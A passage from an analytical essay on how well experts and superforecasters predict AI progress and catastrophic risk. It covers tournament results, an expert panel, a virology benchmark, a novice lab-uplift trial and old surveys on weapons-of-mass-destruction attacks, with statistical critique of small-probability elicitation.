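|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results are far from independent, because language models were improving at everything at once, and anyone who had underestimated the general pace would get all four wrong. Together they are therefore probably not much stronger evidence for the experts' view of AI progress than a single result would be. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour that view by about 65 to one.

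The climate results are another reason for caution about the experts' lead on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI.

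Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and for such events the lowest forecast always scores best.

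### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

The institute had hoped the scores would show whose estimates of catastrophe to trust, but the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This does not rule out a modest connection. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be significant. Scores based on a few dozen questions also depend heavily on luck, which hides part of any real relationship. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in the scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only 0.15. More scored questions would help, and the next large group is due to be scored in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts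 gave it 9%.

There may also be little to find, because worried and unworried participants made similar forecasts about the next few years. They disagreed about questions such as whether governments would regulate in time, which benchmark scores cannot settle. When the Forecasting Research Institute later paired concerned and sceptical forecasters, it found that even the best near-term questions could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

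Higher reciprocal scores, by contrast, went with lower estimates of risk. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. The top fifth was only five people, so this is weak evidence that better forecasters were less worried. The superforecasters' advantage on the measure also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may already have known one another's opinions.

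A good score on ordinary questions still shows that a forecaster can find relevant facts, avoid wishful thinking and express uncertainty sensibly, and someone who lacks those skills is unlikely to show them when forecasting extinction. But Karger points out that most research on accuracy has used questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, whereas the tournament's two groups disagreed over whether the chance of extinction from AI was 3% or 0.38%. Trusting either figure because of the forecasters' records assumes that accuracy on ordinary questions implies accuracy on small probabilities of extinction, and the tournament provides no direct evidence for that.

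### A panel that answers every month

Forecasts from a one-off tournament also go out of date. Those made in 2022 came from people who had not yet seen ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, and *Introducing LEAP* presents the project as a three-year survey. The institute has already revised its account of one question after readers objected to the framing.

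Panelists give a range of possible values as well as a best guess, so the institute can separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. Each accounts for about half of the total variation in the forecasts. Suppose each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the experts' best guesses also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The combined forecast then has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. Anyone who consulted only one expert, or looked only at the spread of best guesses, would therefore underestimate the panel's uncertainty by almost a third.

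Early results suggest that the panel, too, underestimates AI. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years early. A reader pointed out that this score meant five problems out of 15, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points. Even so, the score was already well above the 2026 forecast.

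### What the panel expects to go wrong

The panel's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median probability each group gave to AI causing an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050: 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

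These percentages are much higher than the tournament's mainly because the event is much smaller. A train crash that killed 50 people could count if a faulty AI system caused it. At the value per life that Righetti uses, 50 deaths equal about $440 million in damage, so the threshold for deaths is over 200 times lower than the one for damage. Respondents most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower.

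Both groups also said that, if such an event happened, it had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. People can therefore check this forecast much sooner than any estimate of extinction, although one outcome will be weak evidence about which group forecasts better. If the event happens by 2050, that will favour the experts' 62% over the public's 35% by less than two to one.

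The panelists considered two scenarios when estimating the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow scenario, and at 1%, 5% and 10% in the rapid one. Panelists on both sides agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a catastrophe on that scale could happen.

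Even the rapid-progress figure for 2100 is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular rate of progress. The comparison is loose because the two groups were different people, but it fits the suspicion that the tournament had attracted unusually worried experts. It also means that several years of faster-than-expected progress have not obviously made experts as a whole more pessimistic.

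The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Combined with the estimates above, these shares imply a risk of roughly 5% from other causes in both scenarios. Apparently the experts either did not expect rapid progress to make the world much safer from pandemics or nuclear war, or expected new dangers to offset any such benefit.

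The survey also showed how much a forecast's scoring can depend on its exact wording. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released both models.

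### Cybercrime forecasts as a test

The panel's forecasts of cybercrime are easier to check. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The table compares the median expert's forecasts, in billions of dollars, with what losses would be if they kept growing at the 2022–2025 rate of about 27% a year.

| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 25 | 35 | 46 |
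| Rapid AI progress | 31 | 50 | 70 |
| Recent growth continues | 27 | 43 | 87 |

By 2031 the experts expect lower losses than the trend implies, even if AI progresses rapidly. In that scenario, they forecast that losses will grow by about 34% a year until 2028 and then by 12% a year. They may think defenders will catch up, or they may have been reluctant to forecast a very large number, although they gave a one-in-four chance that losses in the same scenario would reach at least $93 billion. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple trend, so the bottom row is a reasonable standard for judging the panel.

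The forecasts can't be scored as early as their dates suggest, because both sets depend on how capable AI is in 2030. Until then nobody can say for certain which set applies, and the world may end up somewhere between the two scenarios. Even so, if reported losses for 2026 came to $45 billion, both sets of forecasts would have been far too low, whatever happened to AI afterwards.

A panelist who predicts these losses well probably has some understanding of how quickly criminals take up AI and how well their victims adapt, which is relevant to how many people might attempt something worse. But many respondents expected the growth to come from deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages. Even a perfect record of cybercrime forecasts would not test the parts of a catastrophe estimate that depend on whether a self-spreading worm would get out of control or an engineered virus would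 spread.

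## Forecasts compared with a virology test and a laboratory trial

Reported cybercrime is at best an indirect test of forecasts about epidemics. Two results from 2025 are more direct. In both cases, experts and superforecasters had predicted how AI would do on a specific measure of biological skill. They overestimated its effect in one case and underestimated it in the other.

### The virology test

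The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones. Experts set the human standard on this and similar tests, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and permission to consult anything except language models and colleagues (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

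Blind guessing gets a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024, so a good score requires knowledge. But the format also magnifies differences in accuracy. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets a seven-statement question right 21% of the time (0.8⁷). At 88% accuracy per statement, the score nearly doubles to 41%. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the text-only questions, a large gap that doesn't mean the model knew twice as much.

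In their survey of biological risk, Williams and colleagues set the standard at the best of five teams, which is harder to match than the typical expert. Most respondents expected AI to reach this standard only after 2030, at least five years too late, as o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of their answers. Strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, another capability in the survey, probably also came earlier than forecast.

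Justen evaluated 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and the best score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. Participants in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so the missed date probably reflects a general tendency to underestimate how quickly test scores rise.

### The laboratory trial

A model that can diagnose a failed experiment from a description may still be little help to a beginner working in a laboratory. Active Site tested this in a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers randomly assigned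 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and using cells to produce a virus. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the virus cannot replicate by itself, and biologists generally consider it simpler to make than influenza. Participants received objectives but no instructions for reaching them. They couldn't ask anyone for help, but they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

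| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row, the trial's main result, depends on the nine people who succeeded, four with language models and five without. If two more had succeeded with the models and two fewer without them, the rates would have been 7.8% and 3.9%, and the result could have been read as AI doubling a novice's chances.

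Hong and colleagues put the ratio of the two success rates at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. They calculate that if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 36% of the time. It would detect a tripling of the odds 73% of the time.

The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about ten points in favour of the internet group to about seven in favour of the group with AI. A gain of 15 points is therefore hard to believe. AI may still have doubled a small chance, and a doubling matters in a risk model that multiplies factors.

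Other results suggest that the models helped a little. On cell growing, where the difference between the groups was largest, the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison excludes people who dropped out, and it is one of several that Hong and colleagues made. When they divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who never started a task was counted as failing every step of it.

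After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none.

The trial also shows how multiplying separate success rates can understate risk. To explain why AI seemed to help with most of the separate tasks but not the full set, Active Site says that the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each. This is true only if each chance is conditional on completing the earlier tasks. Multiplying the internet group's separate rates of 55%, 18% and 12% gives 1.2%, less than a fifth of the 6.6% who actually completed all three. Participants who did well at one task evidently tended to do well at the others,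 and nobody could attempt to produce a virus before succeeding at growing cells. If experts estimate what share of the whole population could pass each obstacle to an attack, and an analyst multiplies those shares, the result will be too low for the same reason.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. The table compares the median forecasts with the results. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

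| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All 77 respondents | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The forecasts for the AI group were much too high. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would have been about 0.4%. The forecasts for the internet group were more reasonable. At a true rate of 12%, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time, so luck could explain the error.

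Hong and colleagues, who designed the trial, predicted its results less accurately than the forecasters they surveyed, even though they had consulted experts and run pilot tests. They chose the number of participants on the assumption that 40.4% would succeed with AI and 18.8% without. They also expected growing cells to be difficult, since people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The difficult steps were assembling DNA and producing the virus.

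Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters predicted the trial best and virologists worst. That is right for the success rates, but the virologists came closer than the superforecasters on how much AI helps. Dividing each group's median forecast with AI by its median forecast without AI gives an improvement of about a third for the virologists and a doubling for the superforecasters. The virologists' figure is closer to both the combined estimate of 1.42 and the observed ratio of 0.79. Their main mistake was expecting novices to find the work much easier than they did, perhaps because people who do it every day forget how long it took to learn.

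The differences between the groups of forecasters may also be due to chance. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and the superforecasters with the two groups of experts, and none of the four differences was statistically significant. The virologists' higher forecast for the AI group came closest to significance, with a p-value of 0.065. The other p-values were 0.179 for the virologists' internet-only forecast and 0.239 and 0.727 for the superforecasters' comparisons.

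The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the actual respondents to see how often a finding recurred. In more than 75% of the samples, superforecasters gave the lowest medians, biosecurity experts the next lowest and virologists the highest. The institute calls this ordering robust, but it might not hold in almost a quarter of the samples, so it is only suggestive. And since nearly everyone's forecast was too high, any group that tends to give low numbers would have looked accurate. A second trial with a surprisingly high success rate could reverse the accuracy ranking.

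### Why the models helped so little

Language models can greatly improve novices' performance on tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave people with little or no biology experience eight sets of computer-based tasks, including the virology test, and those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models also beat the expert baseline on three of the four tests that had one. The study was small, with only ten people working on the written tests, and some participants already had experience evaluating models. Even so, the fourfold gain is much larger than the factor of about 1.4 in the laboratory trial, which used models of roughly the same generation.

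One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and practising. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a picture to a model, though a photograph of a failed experiment might be the best way to ask what had gone wrong. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so extra use alone would probably have made little difference.

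The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, in which participants had to choose suitable materials and a suitable method before doing any work by hand. They found that only 29 people with AI used materials and a method that could have worked. The original analysis had made manual skill look like the main obstacle, because it counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials and only 12 of them finished the task. But many of the 56 had requested several materials at once and then used the wrong ones.

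On that basis, 12 of 29 people, or 41%, succeeded at the manual part, compared with 21% by the original count. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That is probably an overestimate, since people who chose well may also have been more careful in the manual work. Still, bad advice seems to have been a substantial part of the problem, and better models can fix bad advice more easily than a lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

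### How respondents revised their estimates

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the respondents the trial's results and asked again about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates became less spread out. Respondents cut their forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus by much more. This makes sense, because the risk of an outbreak also depends on whether anyone wants to cause one and on many people who aren't novices.

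Fifteen people, ten of them superforecasters, predicted the trial most accurately across 12 questions. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards. They were somewhat less worried than the rest, but the difference is small compared with the range of opinion within the whole group.

Respondents' answers about future trials are harder to interpret. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk roughly doubled when they imagined a trial showing a fivefold uplift, with 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeding. Yet they had already expected about 25% of the AI group to succeed in the original trial. They had forecast a higher success rate for the internet group, so the imagined effect of AI was larger than they had expected, which may explain part of the increase. People may also react more strongly to a result they are asked to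 assume than to the same result when they merely expect it. If so, the doubling overstates how much their estimates would change after a real trial with that outcome.

After learning the actual results, respondents predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the answers for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, only a result of exactly five successes would fall within that range. Even if the models hadn't improved, chance would often change the number of successes by two or more. The range shows only how much respondents' best guesses differed, and each respondent may have been much less certain. But the narrow range suggests that they had anchored on the figure they had just read.

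### Correcting for opposite errors

The forecasters expected AI to do well on the virology test much later than it did, and they expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. Adjusting either forecast for the error in the other could therefore have made it less accurate. For example, an analyst who had concluded from the virology test that experts underestimate AI might have doubled the trial forecast from 27% to 54%, about ten times the actual rate.

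The two surveys mostly asked about different things. A test score depends on the model alone, and scores had been climbing fast. Success in the laboratory also depends on the novice, the equipment and the difficulty of the work, which people misjudged even where no AI was involved. The timing may also have contributed, since Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, a month after the institute announced that o3 matched the best virologists. That news may have led some respondents to assume that a model with expert knowledge would turn its users into competent technicians. Hong and colleagues also cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of experimental treatments in social science, so some of the error may not be specific to biology.

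It seems better, then, to correct each kind of forecast separately. Analysts should move experts' predicted dates for test scores earlier. When experts assume that a high score will lead to practical success, analysts should reduce the estimated effect unless a trial has measured it. The first correction has stronger support because it is based on many resolved questions, while the second, in biology, depends largely on one trial with nine successes.

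Participants in the trial didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so even those who completed every task had not shown that they could make a dangerous virus on their own. But they had at most 156 hours, and a determined attacker could practise for much longer. An essay by one of the trial's authors, published by METR (2026), which evaluates the capabilities of AI models, says that users can take months to learn how to get the best from a model, and that other developers may need as long to build useful tools around it. The essay adds that the trial tested only novices, and that studying whether AI helps teams of experts will be considerably harder.

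Evidence from 2026 suggests that the gap between test scores and laboratory work is narrowing, at least for some tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. One of OpenAI's 2025 models also wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot that assembled DNA. This was the one core task on which Active Site's AI group had done slightly worse than the internet group. A robot removes the need for manual skill, but only for people who have access to one.

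AI still seems to help experienced scientists less with laboratory work than with desk work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI heavily but benefited less from it in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, finds mixed evidence on whether AI improves people's performance in laboratory tasks.

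Only new trials can show how far the 2025 result still applies, because four leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. The METR essay proposes a trial about every six months and puts the cost of the first at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test. Each new trial would also test forecasts of practical effects again, which is necessary for learning how to correct them. If 15% of novices succeeded with 2026 models, for example, the forecast of 7% would suggest that respondents had overreacted to a single surprising result.

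## Small probabilities for events that have never happened

Older surveys about weapons of mass destruction come closer to testing forecasts of actual attacks than the virology test and the laboratory trial, which did not test any. The surveys' organisers asked experts how likely various attacks were within five or ten years, and those periods have now passed.

### Forecasts whose time has run out

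In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security. The 85 who replied included former defence secretaries and nuclear scientists. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported these estimates for attacks anywhere in the world:

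| | Five years, median | Five years, average | Ten years, median | Ten years, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The experts disagreed widely. On the ten-year nuclear question, one person answered 0% and four answered 100%. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras puts the standard deviation at about 26 percentage points and concludes there was no consensus.

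*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks had happened by 2024. The chemical question is the least clear-cut, because Lugar asked about a "major" attack with "numerous fatalities" and defined neither term. Insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs carrying chlorine in 2007, but the explosions caused most of the deaths. The Syrian government's sarin attack near Damascus in 2013 killed hundreds of people, but Lugar had asked only about attacks by terrorists.

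*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) reports a Delphi study on biological attacks, run a decade after the Lugar survey. The 59 participants were past and present US officials, academics and people from industry, according to an Ars Technica article reposted as *Risk* (2015). On average they gave a 57.5% chance of a large-scale attack affecting at least 100 people within ten years, with answers ranging from 1% to 100%. Participants with a background in biology gave lower estimates, and baby boomers tended to give higher ones than younger participants. The age difference is hard to explain by the evidence alone.

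The ten years ended in August 2025 without any publicly known attack of that size. One could have gone unrecognized, and the participants thought a covert attack more likely than an open one. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning by putting salmonella in salad bars, and investigators took about a year to establish that it was deliberate. The event therefore had a precedent. If the Oregon attack was the only one of its kind in the fifty years before the study, a simple count would have given a chance of about 18% for the next ten years, less than a third of the panel's average.

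In December 2008, a commission created by the US Congress said that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* says that the commission's report arguably did not substantiate this prediction.

### What a quiet decade proves

Ten years without an attack barely help distinguish an annual risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%, but they are much stronger evidence against the high forecasts in these surveys. A forecaster who puts the chance of an attack at *p* puts the chance of no attack at 1 − *p*. The table compares several forecasts with one of 1%.

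| Forecast of an attack | Probability given to no attack | Odds in favour of the rival after no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 1.01 to 1 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.24 to 1 |
| 57.5% | 42.5% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 9.9 to 1 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 to 1 |

The four people who were certain of a nuclear attack were wrong. The median expert, who said 20%, has hardly anything to answer for.

Commentators have often judged the experts' estimates more harshly than this. Lugar had put the combined risk of all four kinds of attack at up to 50% over five years, so five years without an attack was about as likely as not. Four years after his report, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) nevertheless suggested that the five-year estimates could be valid only if 2010 turned out to be gruesome. Booker and colleagues calculate that an expert who gave a 15% chance for each five-year period would have had a 52% chance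 of seeing no attack in twenty years, but they still call the experts' predictive ability poor and think that most of them should have answered below 10%.

Booker and colleagues also calculate how far the average forecast should move. Treating the spread of answers as the starting belief, they find that one quiet decade lowers the ten-year nuclear estimate from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offer this only as an illustration, because they doubt that the survey is a sound starting point. A rougher calculation gives each expert a weight equal to the probability they gave to what happened, so that someone who said 90% counts for a tenth as much as someone who said 0%. If the answers have an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, the reweighted average is

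*m* − *s*²/(1 − *m*)

With an average of 29.2% and a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, this lowers the estimate to about 20%. Nearly all of the drop comes from giving less weight to the most alarmed experts. If every expert had answered 29.2%, the standard deviation would be zero and the average would not change.

Several forecasts together are a better test. Lugar's combined figure for ten years was as much as 70%. Booker and colleagues could not work out where this came from, but combining the medians as if the four risks were independent gives 67% for ten years and 48% for five, close to Lugar's 70% and 50%. The 70% figure implies a 30% chance that the decade after 2005 would pass without the forecast event, and the Delphi panel's average implies a 42.5% chance for the decade after 2015. The chance of two quiet decades was therefore about 13% on the panels' forecasts, but 81%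 for someone who expected a 10% risk in each decade. Two quiet decades thus favour the 10% forecast over the panels' forecasts by about six to one. The commission's forecast adds little, since its five years fall within Lugar's ten.

Lugar's experts also did badly when asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, a question whose answer was not zero. Their median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea, which carried out its first test in 2006, was the only one. Most respondents were nearly right about the first five years, but only three of the 63 who answered the twenty-year question expected fewer than two new nuclear states. The experts agreed far more here than they did about attacks, and Lugar called the five- and ten-year estimates extremely consistent.

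Governments may have prevented some of what the experts expected. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. A warning can also help prevent what it warns of, and Lugar published the survey for that purpose. But the experts were supposed to account for government responses in their estimates, so successful prevention only partly excuses their errors.

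Their incentives may also have inflated their estimates. In a Wall Street Journal column that Booker and colleagues reproduce, the journalist Carl Bialik argued that arms experts tend to overstate risks because greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. Lugar had warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found 119 later documents that cite the survey, and they class only 14 of them as critical.

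The old surveys give reason to suspect that panels of threat specialists lean towards alarm, but it would be a mistake to divide today's AI estimates by a factor taken from this record. The weapons panels gave chances of tens of per cent for attacks that might have killed a few hundred people or fewer, whereas an annual risk of 0.3% for a far deadlier epidemic amounts to only about 3% over a decade. These estimates are too different for the old surveys to show whether 0.3% should be 0.03%.

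### How the format changes the answer

A respondent's answer also depends on how the organiser asks the question. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people give far lower estimates of catastrophic risk when asked for odds of "1 in X" than when asked for a percentage. For human extinction, the difference was several orders of magnitude, which is larger than most of the disagreements between experts and superforecasters.

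Asking for percentages probably raises estimates because people like whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks an event has a 1 in 100,000 chance has to type 0.001%, which looks like a mistake. With odds, the same person types a large round number and could easily add three more zeros. Low estimates given as odds are not necessarily more accurate, since people also commonly say "one in a million" to mean "very unlikely".

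Lugar's respondents seem to have used the percentage scale loosely at higher values too. On the ten-year nuclear question, 13 people gave an answer between 50% and 59%, but only one answered in the forties and one in the sixties. Booker and colleagues infer that many experts had written exactly 50%. Some of them may have meant that they had no idea. If all 13 answered 50%, leaving them out would lower the average only from 29% to 25%. Careless answers would distort the average much more for a rare event. If 95 people in a hundred believe that a risk is 0.01% and five carelessly answer 10%, the average is 0.51%, about fifty times what nearly everyone believes. Taking the median removes that problem, but it doesn't help if most of the panel has rounded up to 1%.

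Small probabilities are especially prone to this kind of error because people can overstate them by much more than they can understate them. Someone whose true belief is 0.01% can overstate it by many percentage points but can understate it by at most 0.01 percentage points. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's extinction estimates might be too high or too low.

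Organisers could test which format produces more accurate estimates by using rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or failures of a particular type of aircraft part. However, a format that works for lightning may not work for epidemics. Until somebody runs this test with the kinds of expert who sit on AI panels, it would be sensible to give each format to half the panel and publish both results, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on the format.

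Organisers can also misread answers to a question they worded themselves. In its early reports from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, outperform any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. Readers objected that respondents had been asked which scenario would be closest to reality, so even a high figure for "rapid" would not mean that they expected everything in the description to come true.

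The second objection was more serious. The institute had asked experts to forecast what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario in December 2030. One expert might see a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that the whole panel picks "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. Another might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both should answer 23% for "rapid", although only the first thinks rapid progress is possible.

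The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording. Its report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The correction is clear and came quickly, but readers still don't have the probability they wanted. The episode also shows that shorter summaries need care, since the original sentence was easier to quote than the corrected one.

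### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for their scepticism about claims made for AI, think governments should not rely on such estimates at all. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, sets out where a trustworthy probability could come from. An insurer estimates the chance of a car accident from a reference class, a large set of similar cases. For AI-caused extinction there are no past cases, and nobody can say which other events are similar enough to count. A probability can also come from a well-tested theory, as when a card player works out the odds of a hand, but there is no such theory of how advanced AI would affect society.

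The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment. People trust a weather forecaster's judgment because they can check it against the weather on thousands of days, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no comparable record exists for catastrophes. They conclude that an estimate of extinction risk is a feeling expressed as a number, and that a government needs better grounds for restricting what people may do. They are more favourable towards forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check.

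Checking small probabilities against a forecaster's record takes many events. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for each of a series of unrelated events whose true probability is 0.1%. Each non-event favours the lower figure by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to one, so reaching odds of ten to one takes about 250 non-events in a row. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01% in the same way takes about 2,500. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had only 38 resolved questions by mid-2025.

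Two hundred and fifty questions is a lot, but an organiser could ask about defaults by particular governments, eruptions of particular volcanoes and coups in stable countries, and find out within a year or two whether the events a forecaster puts at 1% happen about 1% of the time. This would answer only part of the objection, because eruptions and defaults have reference classes, and a forecaster could do well on them by looking up how often they happen.

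Analysts of AI risk have to take their reference classes from other kinds of events. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti's comparisons with past bioterrorism and with assassination attempts gave rates that differed tenfold. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the choice of reference class decides the answer. Still, anyone who accepts both comparisons as relevant has reason to doubt an estimate a thousand times higher than either rate.

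### Replies to the critics

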